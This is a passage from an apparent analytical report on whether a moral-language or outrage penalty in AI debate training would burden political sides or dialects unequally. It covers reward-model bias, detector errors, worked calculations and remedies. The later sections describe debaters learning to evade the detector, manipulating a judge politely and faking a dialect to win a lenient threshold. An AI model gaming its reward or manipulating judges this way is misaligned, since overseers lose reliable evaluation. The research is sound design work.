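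In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, less toxic. One method trained it further on nontoxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered it as it generated text. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state, and GeDi mixes in predictions from a second, smaller model. The last method generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. All four relied on a collection of online comments that people had labeled for toxicity.

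The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each next word from 20 equally likely ones. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English (AAE) as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets, and this ratio climbed to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength. Perplexity becomes extreme under strong steering (it was nearly infinite at GeDi's default setting), so the direction of the change is more informative than the figure of 400.

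Perplexity also doesn't show what a model writes, so Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those from the original GPT-2. All the methods were worse at staying on topic when the tweet was in AAE. Workers judged GeDi's continuations more on-topic than GPT-2's only half as often for AAE tweets as for white-aligned ones.

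Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, mainly studied filtering the training data. They removed web pages with high scores from Perspective, the toxicity detector, before training a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. When the models continued harmless opening texts 25 times each, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the texts, and the model trained with the strictest filter did so for 17%.

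But the filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned ones, and more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than about male actors. The original model had predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group in the test, but predictions for these sentences worsened most, so the filter created a new gap as well as widening an old one.

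Another of their findings applies more directly to a penalty. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very toxic to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The same could happen in debate, because as debaters stop writing genuinely outraged passages, the base rate p falls and mistaken flags make up a larger share of all flags. A detector's skew could be tolerable at the start of training and much worse by the end, so a designer should keep rechecking the detector's errors on the debaters' latest speeches.

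Later research has mostly examined how models treat AAE in general, without isolating the effect of toxicity training. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested predicted mainstream English better than AAE, even when the preceding text was in AAE. The models differed more when they had to choose between a mainstream English and an AAE continuation of an AAE text. Phi-4 chose mainstream English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time. So current models can still favor mainstream English, but these results don't show whether detoxifying one of them would do as much harm as it did to GPT-2.

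### Reward models and African American English

A reward model is trained on people's preferences and produces scores for training another model. Annotators see two replies to a prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns scores r that fit their choices:

probability that A beats B = exp(r of A) / (exp(r of A) + exp(r of B))

A designer might use such a model to judge a debate, or to reward good writing alongside the judge's verdict. If the model scored one dialect higher than others, that would add to the penalty's skew.

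In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle African American English (AAE). They used RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply, and removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 examples. They then converted the prompts and replies into AAE using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had helped check the rules. In earlier ratings of converted social media posts, they gave the conversions 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

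All 17 models picked the better reply less often in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, averaging 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new mistakes involved safety. One model scored a refusal higher when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

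The researchers also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations and the number of models with a reliable gap in each direction. Positive gaps mean that mainstream English scored higher.

| Texts compared | Range of gaps | Models favoring mainstream English | Models favoring AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted examples | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
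| Pairs written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |
| Converted replies to an AAE prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |
| Converted replies to a mainstream prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 |

A model trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in AAE. Some users might want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

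The second row gives reason for caution about the others, because more models favored AAE than mainstream English across its 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. The conversion rules may have produced text that looks odd in any dialect, and the reward models may have given it lower scores for that reason. However, the human-written texts had no prompts, so they were unlike the conversations the models were built to score. The large gaps are well established for converted text, but it is uncertain whether they hold for AAE as people write it.

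*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no uniform penalty for African American English (AAE). Reward models scored single words found only in AAE higher than words found only in standard English, but AAE in full reasoning problems lowered the reward by an amount that depended on the task and the model. A designer will therefore have to test a particular reward model on quoted AAE testimony to know how it treats such text.

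None of these researchers trained a model on the scores they measured, so the effect on what a debater would write is a prediction.

### Political lean in reward models

Reward models can favor political positions as well as dialects. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The two statements in each pair were on the same topic and similar in style and length. All three existing reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The larger models leaned further left, though the models also differed in training data.

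Annotators' politics could explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on true and false statements instead of human preferences. They used three model sizes and four collections of statements, covering topics such as science questions and everyday facts, and removed the small amount of political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean for one collection but no clear match for the other three, so style probably doesn't explain most of the result, and the researchers leave the cause open.

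The lean also depended on the topic. For the three existing models, left-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, but on taxation right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher. A reward model used as a judge could therefore favor the left-leaning side in a debate about carbon emissions and the right-leaning side in a debate about income tax.

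Tests based on opinion surveys gave quite different results. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored the possible answers to 493 American survey questions with seven reward models, then converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models matched best with people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly with people at the political extremes. Fulay and colleagues also tested at least one of the seven models, UltraRM.

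The two findings are compatible because one test measures which of two opposing statements scores higher, while the other measures which group's spread of answers the scores most resemble. A reward model with only weak preferences gives every answer a similar probability, so it may match whichever group is most divided. Describing a group in the prompt barely changed the reward models' preferences, so a designer probably can't correct a lean just by prompting the reward model to be conservative or liberal.

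The political lean of ordinary language models also depends on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, their votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones about equally often. An AI judge with left-leaning opinions might likewise favor the status quo more than the left in its verdicts.

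Reward models can also be biased when their average bias is near zero. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models preferred text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion but preferred text that fit stereotypes about gender and profession, and the two tendencies canceled out in the average.

### Which moral words earn reward

Christian and colleagues come closest to measuring how reward models treat moral vocabulary. They gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by the scores the models gave them. The answers included words from version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

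Neither pattern matches American liberals or conservatives, because each mixes individualizing and binding foundations. Some of the results may have little to do with values. When the prompt was to name the worst thing ever, the order reversed for care words, as one would expect, but the pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity words stayed the same. One family of models may give those words higher scores whatever the question is.

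Christian and colleagues traced a related difference to the models' original training. Llama-based reward models favored words about achievement and ability, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". When they trained new reward models from both families on identical preferences, the gap narrowed, but overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A large gap remained between two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Switching to a judge from another model family may therefore change which moral words earn reward, even if the penalty stays the same.

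General writing style can have a similar effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favor the phrasing of its own model family, which would give some debaters an advantage unrelated to their arguments.

### Changing a model's politics through its reward

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards with different political weights and then measured the models' politics. They broke Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 329 separately scored behaviors and used a weighted sum of 89 of those scores as the reward. Liberal and conservative argumentation had separate scores.

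The researchers raised the weight on conservative argumentation and lowered the weight on liberal argumentation by the same amount. For each question, they picked the candidate response with the highest total score, then trained three models on those responses. All three models moved toward conservative positions, including on political topics left out of the training. Across all the weights the researchers tried, the models' politics varied about as much as politics vary among existing models.

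A moral-language penalty that fell mostly on one side's arguments would be a weaker, accidental version of this change, and it might shift a model's politics on subjects it had never debated. But Gaebler and colleagues targeted political argument, and moral vocabulary is a much weaker sign of a person's politics. Their models could also choose which position to take. A debater that has to argue each side equally often can't respond to the penalty by changing sides, so the penalty might change only how it argues.

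Itemized rewards also offer some protection against biased labels. When trained on preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models mostly reproduced the bias, while the itemized reward passed on much less of it. A designer can also see and change the weight on each item, which is impossible when one number combines everything.

Another option is to reward balance directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge rates political bias in sentiment on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. A response rated 3 earns four points, one rated 2 or 4 earns two, and one rated 1 or 5 earns one. This reward suits a chatbot that should treat both sides alike, but it would need some adaptation for debate, where each debater is supposed to argue for one side.

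### Debaters with opinions of their own

AI debaters can favor one side before any penalty applies. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and contentious issues, and kept 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the position they had already favored.

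Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model favored, it usually preferred the ones against the model's own position. It found them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. This would be surprising if models argued better for what they believe. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge favored the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, across all pairs of debaters. A debater on that side would often win even with the weaker argument.

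If AI debaters and judges both lean left on a question, the conservative side may start at a disadvantage, which a penalty for outrage could increase or partly offset. Carro and colleagues also found that the models attacked their opponents' arguments more when defending a position they didn't favor. They did not test whether these attacks were angrier in tone, but if they are, the debater on the disfavored side would also be flagged for outrage more often.

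The debaters also adapted to the judge. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. When they gave no description, it rarely departed from its earlier answer. The debaters' moral vocabulary may also follow the judge's values.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

A penalty is worth its side effects only if judges need the protection, which seems to depend on the judge. In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues compared 507 people with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as work on mirror life. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, their accuracy did not improve.

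The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly and because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Still, training requires so many verdicts that a designer will probably use AI judges for most of them, and debate was less reliable with AI judges than with people.

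Groups of human judges improved from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it with voting weighted by confidence or a similar measure. Groups of AI judges showed no significant gain. When copies of the same AI judge discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In groups of different models, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer. A panel of different models is worth testing as an alternative to a penalty, since it might make the judge harder to manipulate without scoring anyone's vocabulary.

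People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### The missing experiment

None of these debate experiments penalized moral language, and no published experiment appears to have tested such a penalty. The 2021 toxicity studies are the closest substitute, but they had no judge. A detoxified model gained nothing by keeping language that the classifier flagged, whereas a debater can still benefit from a flagged passage if it persuades the judge. A debater might therefore keep the moral claims its case depends on and drop optional material, such as the exact wording of a quotation in AAE.

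Researchers could test directly whether the penalty is neutral by training two sets of debaters from the same model, one with the penalty and one without, and having each set argue both sides of the same political questions. If the penalty is neutral, the left should win about as often in both sets. The researchers would also have to compare the speeches, because win rates could stay level even if debaters on both sides stopped using one moral vocabulary. Readers from both parties should make that comparison, rather than the detector behind the penalty. The researchers could also ask both sets of models about political topics that never came up in training, as Gaebler and colleagues did, to find out whether the penalty had affected the models outside the debates.

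## Calculating who would pay the penalty

Until someone runs that experiment, arithmetic is the best way to estimate how much each side would lose under a skewed penalty. The three examples here are only illustrations. In each one, a speech has ten passages, a win is worth 1 and every flag subtracts 0.02. A flag therefore offsets two percentage points of win probability, or "two points" for short. The figure of 0.02 is arbitrary, and doubling it would double every loss below. The other inputs come from tweets, Reddit comments and news articles, because nobody has measured them in AI debates.

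### Base rates

Suppose a detector scores passages for moral language, and the designer sets the threshold to flag the top 10% of passages in a Republican style. Suppose also that the scores of passages in a Democratic style follow the same bell curve, moved up by 0.39 standard deviations, the largest gap between the parties that Wang and Inbar found in congressional tweets.

The top 10% of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above its average. For the Democratic style, the same threshold is 1.28 − 0.39 = 0.89 standard deviations above average, and about 19% of passages lie beyond it. In ten passages, the Republican-style debater can expect 1.0 flag and the Democratic-style debater 1.9, so the Democratic-style debater can expect to lose 1.7 more points. If the gap were 0.19 standard deviations, the smallest in the tweets, the difference would be less than one point.

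The choice of threshold also matters.

| Republican-style passages flagged | Democratic-style passages flagged | Ratio | Extra cost of the Democratic style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 2.6 | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 18.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 65.2% | 1.3 | 3.0 points |

An auditor who compares ratios would be most alarmed by the highest threshold, although it costs the Democratic-style debater the least.

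The gap may also change with political power. Democrats' scores rose by as much as 0.45 standard deviations after the 2016 election. With the same detector, a rise that large would have raised a 10% flag rate to about 20%.

### Detector errors

Now suppose four of the ten passages each appeal to one moral foundation and the other six appeal to none. The designer runs five detectors, one per foundation, on every passage. One debater appeals to care and fairness (the individualizing foundations), and the other appeals to loyalty, authority and sanctity (the binding foundations).

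A real appeal affects only one of the five detectors, raising its chance of a flag from the false positive rate (FPR) to 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR). Four appeals therefore add

extra flags = 4 × (1 − FNR − FPR)

averaged over the foundations in each family. With the error rates that Skórski and Landowska found for Claude Sonnet 4 on Twitter in *The Moral Gap*, which used the any-annotator rule, the extra flags are

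care and fairness: 4 × (0.407 + 0.481) / 2 = 1.8

loyalty, authority and sanctity: 4 × (0.241 + 0.278 + 0.259) / 3 = 1.0

so the debater who appeals to care and fairness pays 1.5 points more. The error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment*, where Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels, instead give

care and fairness: 4 × (0.570 + 0.649) / 2 = 2.4

loyalty, authority and sanctity: 4 × (0.612 + 0.600 + 0.800) / 3 = 2.7

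and now the other debater pays more, by 0.5 points.

Sonnet 4 would presumably flag a speech in much the same way under either rule, because the rule changes only which passages count as appeals. The first result applies to a debater whose appeals to loyalty are so faint that few readers notice them, and the second to one whose appeals most readers would recognize.

The same calculation for other kinds of text reverses the result again.

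| Text and labeling rule | Extra flags, care and fairness | Extra flags, loyalty, authority and sanctity | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, any annotator | 1.8 | 1.0 | Care and fairness, by 1.5 points |
| Reddit, any annotator | 1.6 | 1.2 | Care and fairness, by 0.8 points |
| Twitter, estimated truth | 2.4 | 2.7 | Loyalty, authority and sanctity, by 0.5 points |
| Reddit, estimated truth | 2.8 | 2.9 | Loyalty, authority and sanctity, by 0.3 points |
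| News, estimated truth | 2.8 | 2.0 | Care and fairness, by 1.6 points |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the other two models with results for all three kinds of text in *Beyond Human Judgment*, follow the same pattern. Appeals to the binding foundations would get slightly more extra flags than appeals to care and fairness on Twitter and Reddit, but fewer in news articles. For Sonnet 4, the higher count for the binding foundations on Twitter depends entirely on sanctity. Loyalty and authority alone would give 2.4 extra flags, the same as care and fairness.

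All these figures assume that a detector's false-positive rate does not depend on which other foundations are present, which is probably wrong. Sonnet 4 marked all five foundations in a Reddit comment that called a therapist's conduct immoral and disrespectful, so one strong moral passage can trigger several detectors at once. A moderate effect of this kind would change the result. For example, the 1.5-point gap under the any-annotator rule would disappear if the care detector's false-positive rate were 52% on binding appeals, rather than its overall rate of 34%.

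Both debaters would also lose many points for moral language they didn't use. Under the any-annotator rule, the five false positive rates add up to 0.85 flags per passage, so a speech with no moral language would lose 17 points. Under the estimated truth, it would lose 24. This loss is the same for both sides, but it would teach them to write fewer passages.

A designer could reduce the waste by penalizing at most one flag per passage. At Sonnet 4's error rates for detecting any moral content, the example speech would get 5.4 flags, compared with about ten from five separate detectors. Skórski and Landowska did not report those rates by moral foundation, so it is unclear who would be penalized more.

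### Dialect

Dialect leads to the largest penalty. A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained in 2019 wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English (AAE) and 9% of those in white-aligned English. At those rates, a debater who wrote ten inoffensive passages in AAE would get 4.6 flags on average, and one who wrote them in white-aligned English would get 0.9. The difference is 3.7 flags, or 7.4 points.

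To earn the same average reward, the debater with the AAE style would have to win 53.7% of debates between the two, since

0.537 − 4.6 × 0.02 = 0.463 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.445

Few debaters would write a whole speech in AAE, though. A debater who quoted an AAE-speaking witness in two of the ten passages would lose about 1.5 points more than one whose witness spoke white-aligned English.

Newer classifiers may do much better. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports false positive rates of 4.4% for AAE and 2.7% for white-aligned English. At those rates, the AAE style would lose only 0.3 points. When hate speech was equally common in both dialects in the training data, the gap reversed, with rates of 6.2% for AAE and 7.7% for white-aligned English. But Zhou and colleagues trained the same type of model on tweets from the same collection,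 and it wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. A designer shouldn't assume that the old gap has persisted or that it has disappeared.

### Which remedy fixes what

Correcting a detector's errors may not address a real difference in base rates, and correcting for either problem does not fix a definition that leaves out one side's moral concerns.

| Remedy | Base rates | Detector errors | Definition | Main cost |
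|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap tests | No effect | Reveal them | Reveal gaps | Writing and checking matched pairs |
| Politically balanced labels | No effect | Reduce some | Broaden it | More labels, and possibly more dialect skew |
| Separate thresholds | Can cancel them out | Can equalize one type | No effect | More missed abuse, and a way to cheat |
| Penalizing only attacks on persons | Removes moral vocabulary from the count | May keep dialect errors | Replaces it | Polite manipulation is free |
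| Showing flags to the judge | Judge may allow for them | Judge may overrule them | Judge may overrule it | Judge may trust the flags too much |

### Swap tests

A swap test for skew between moral vocabularies could have four steps:

1. Write pairs of passages that make the same claim about the same people, such as "Closing the clinic hurts our veterans" and "Closing the clinic betrays our veterans".
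2. Ask readers from both parties whether the two versions are equally strong, and drop the pairs that are not.
3. Run both versions through the exact detector, prompt and threshold that the penalty will use.
4. Count the pairs in which the detector flags only one version.

The gap in flag rates is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs. Suppose that in 200 pairs the detector flags only the "betrays" version 30 times and only the "hurts" version 10 times. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 either way. In a speech with ten such passages, the "betrays" wording would draw one extra flag on average, for a penalty of two points. The test can't detect a difference in how often the two sides make moral arguments, because it gives both sides the same number.

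Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show that a swap test can find differences between groups that an ordinary accuracy test misses. They put the names of seven groups into the same 421 sentence templates and had four language models classify the results as hateful or not. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full test set, yet two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models also seemed to flag harmless text about some groups too often, but this difference largely vanished when the wording was the same, because it came from reclaimed slurs that the test set includes for only some of the groups. A swap test has to leave those slurs out because they have no equivalent for the other groups, so a designer has to check them separately.

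Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigrants. The gap for women remained, and one model began to miss more of the hate against immigrants. A designer who tries to correct a detector by listing moral concerns in its prompt should therefore repeat the swap test afterward. Taking a vote among several models may not help much either, since all four made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

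The result also depends on how people write the swaps. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) measured how much different changes to texts that mention Islam lowered their toxicity scores from Perspective. Replacing individual words lowered the score by 0.08 on average, while having a language model rewrite the text lowered it by 0.15. Perspective may have treated all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, so that exchanging one religion for another hid the problem. Similarly, swapping "cruel" for "disloyal" could show no gap even if the detector flags both words far too often.

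Dialect swaps are just as sensitive to how the text is converted and what it is about. Mire and colleagues found that reward models consistently favored mainstream English only when the AAE versions were produced by rules. Elle found that the favored dialect can change with the subject. Averaged over ten reward models, problems about algorithms scored 0.43 higher in standard English, while planning problems scored 0.14 higher in AAE. A swap test for debate should therefore use the topics the debaters will argue about.

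AI companies use a related test on their chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A language model grades whether each pair of responses is even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the grades, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Four of the six models tested scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness.

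*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports much lower scores from another set of mirrored requests. Its judge checked for 38 specific manipulation techniques, and no leading model scored above 47.4% for consistent tone. The two tests used different sets of models, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between the models. But a system could easily pass one test and fail the other, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Anthropic's test also covers mainly US politics and single responses, so it provides little evidence about debates with several turns.

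A designer can train a detector on swapped pairs as well as test it on them. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) compares three ways of doing this for toxicity: hiding identity words from the classifier, adding swapped copies to its training data, and penalizing it for scoring a copy differently from the original. The improvement may apply only to the words used in training, which is a serious limitation for moral language because its vocabulary is much larger than a list of identity groups.

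### Politically balanced labels

The makers of a detector that has learned one side's idea of moralizing can collect labels from both sides. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant toward LGBTQ+ people. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than either group agreed with Republicans (0.41 and 0.40). A majority vote would therefore tend to overrule the Republican more often than the other two, even though each group had one vote.

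All three people chose different labels for 11.3% of the comments, and Pofcher and colleagues left those comments out of the data for their combined classifier. A designer who did the same might remove some of the passages on which the parties' moral views differ most. Classifiers trained separately on each group's labels also disagreed. The Democratic and independent classifiers agreed at 0.67, and the Republican one agreed with each of them at 0.57.

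Larger panels can show how divided each group is. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) used 20 people per comment, with at least six Republicans, six Democrats and six independents. Pofcher and colleagues paid 10 cents per label. At that price, labeling 10,000 passages would cost $3,000 with three people per passage and $20,000 with 20. An AI company could easily afford this once, but it would have to pay again whenever the debaters' style changed enough to make the old labels unrepresentative.

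*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to reuse labels by training a system to predict how each annotator would label a new text. The designer then chooses the makeup of a jury, and the system predicts its verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, their choices changed 14% of the toxicity classifications. The share of nonwhite members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original pool of annotators. For debate, a designer could specify equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, but the system can only predict the judgments of the kinds of people who labeled the original data.

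*Annotators with Attitudes* by Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive than liberals did. Replacing a mostly liberal panel with a politically balanced one might therefore make a toxicity detector fairer to conservative arguments but even less fair to quotations in AAE. Telling the annotators which dialect they are reading might offset some of the added bias against AAE.

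### Separate thresholds

A designer can also leave the detector unchanged and give each group its own threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) explains how to do this under two fairness standards, equalized odds and equal opportunity. For a toxicity penalty, equalized odds requires that groups have equal false positive rates on inoffensive passages and equal false negative rates on offensive ones, which can require some randomness in the thresholds. Equal opportunity applies only to cases that deserve the good outcome. Here the good outcome is avoiding a flag, so only the false positive rates must be equal, and one fixed threshold per group is enough.

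In the dialect example, reducing false positives would make the detector miss more offensive passages. If the scores of inoffensive AAE passages follow a bell curve, lowering their false positive rate from 46% to 9% means raising the threshold by 1.24 standard deviations. If offensive AAE passages score two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, the old threshold would miss 3% of them and the new one about a quarter. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in a tool from the Fairlearn software package that searches for the best combination of thresholds. The tool satisfies the chosen standard exactly, but often with a significant loss of accuracy.

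Separate thresholds can even cancel a difference in base rates. In the first example, raising the threshold for Democratic-style text by 0.39 standard deviations would make the two flag rates equal, though equal flag rates may not be the right goal. The designer would have to readjust the threshold whenever the parties' use of moral language changed, as it did after the 2016 election.

Setting thresholds by group also takes a lot of data from every group. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 safe items in English. The gap was 8 percentage points, but one more mistake in the smaller group would have doubled it. With samples that small, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting an 8-point gap.

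Debaters could exploit separate thresholds too. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) finds that when people change their behavior to get a better result, a classifier that was made fairer by being more selective could become less fair than the ordinary classifier it replaced. That analysis assumes that people can't lie about their group. An AI debater can write in any style, so it could add a few AAE phrases to get the more lenient threshold and then insult its opponent. Separate thresholds are therefore poorly suited to debate, unless someone other than the debater determines the group, for example by marking quotations from real witnesses.

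### Penalizing only attacks on persons

A narrower penalty would apply only to attacks on people. A debater would lose reward for calling the opponent a heartless fool, but not for calling a fine cruel or a camp a desecration. This would remove most of the skew between moral vocabularies, because the language of care or sanctity would not itself be penalized.

The narrower target doesn't remove the dialect problem. In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, the average insult score was 0.117 for AAE and 0.043 for standard English, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio was 1.9 for toxicity in general and 1.3 for threats, although both average threat scores were below 0.01. Some of the difference may reflect real differences between the texts, but these figures give no reason to expect an insult detector to be fairer to AAE than a toxicity detector.

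Personal attacks are also hard to distinguish consistently from attacks on a group. In Wang and Song's test, models treated a sentence about "women like you" as aimed at one person, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on the group. One model showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. This evidence comes from the reasons the models gave, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. A penalty limited to attacks on individuals might flag the sentence about women and ignore the one about trans people. Penalizing both kinds of attack would avoid that particular inconsistency.

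Even then, the designer would have to separate attacks on groups from political argument. One sentence in the test set claims that more immigrants in government would ruin the country. The test set labels it hateful, but the same model classified it as legitimate commentary on policy. Sentences like that would be common in a debate about immigration, and the two sides might well disagree about which ones deserve a penalty.

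The bigger drawback is that a debater could freely manipulate the judge while staying polite. An exaggerated story about a suffering child, for example, attacks nobody. A designer who mainly wants civil debates may accept this, but one who worries about emotional manipulation would lose most of the protection.

### Debaters that learn to avoid the detector

As long as flags reduce a debater's reward, the debater has a reason to avoid flagged words while keeping the appeal. If a rewording keeps a passage equally persuasive but lowers its chance of being flagged from 46% to 9%, the debater gains 0.37 × 0.02 = 0.0074, or about three-quarters of a point. That gain is tiny in one debate, but training over thousands of debates can reinforce it.

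The closest evidence on this kind of evasion comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which warns that rewarding balanced tone alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusals. The paper's method multiplies the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer gets no reward from it. Training with this combined score and a separate helpfulness reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for consistent tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

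In debate, the reward for winning already discourages hedging, because a debater who won't commit to a position will usually lose. The greater danger is manipulation without any language that a detector would flag. For example, a debater can say that a speech was popular but contained errors, or that it contained errors but was popular. The two versions use nearly the same words but leave different impressions. A word list can't detect that difference, and a classifier trained to recognize outrage wasn't trained to detect it.

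This kind of learning could also change which debaters are penalized most. If appeals to loyalty have more unflagged synonyms than appeals to fairness, debaters who appeal to loyalty can avoid more of the penalty, and a detector that seemed to treat both appeals equally at the start of training will stop doing so. A designer should therefore repeat the swap test throughout training. People who cannot see the flags should also rate how manipulative the speeches are. If flags become rarer but the ratings don't improve, the debaters have only learned to avoid the detector.

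### Showing flags to the judge

The designer could show the flags to the judge and let the verdict alone determine the reward, instead of subtracting reward for flags. A judge who sees that the detector has flagged a quotation in AAE, or a sober point about unfairness, can ignore the flag. This could help with every source of skew, but only if the judge recognizes the skew.

Context can help people make such corrections, as it did when Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect. But knowing the dialect gave annotators a reason to be lenient, whereas a flag gives a judge a reason to be suspicious. The judge might also need to know the dialect to tell when a flag is wrong.

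If the judge trusts the flags too much, this remedy could do more harm than the penalty. Suppose each visible flag lowers a debater's chance of winning by two points. The opponent gains those two points, so the gap between their rewards grows by four, whereas the penalty would widen it by two. In the dialect example, the gap would be 14.8 points instead of the 7.4 under the penalty.

Before training any debaters, a designer can measure how the detector's flags affect judges' verdicts. Judges would see the same debates with the detector's flags, with no flags, or with the same number of flags placed at random. If random flags change the verdicts almost as much as real ones, the judges are mostly reacting to the presence of a flag rather than to the passage it marks.

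## Whether an unequal burden would be unfair

If the penalty takes more reward from one side of a debate than from the other, that side may simply break the rule more often, in which case it has no grounds for complaint. But the rule itself may be unfair if it forbids something that one side needs and the other can easily do without. Research on suspended Twitter accounts shows that the size of the gap is of little help in telling which of these is true.

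### Unequal suspensions on Twitter

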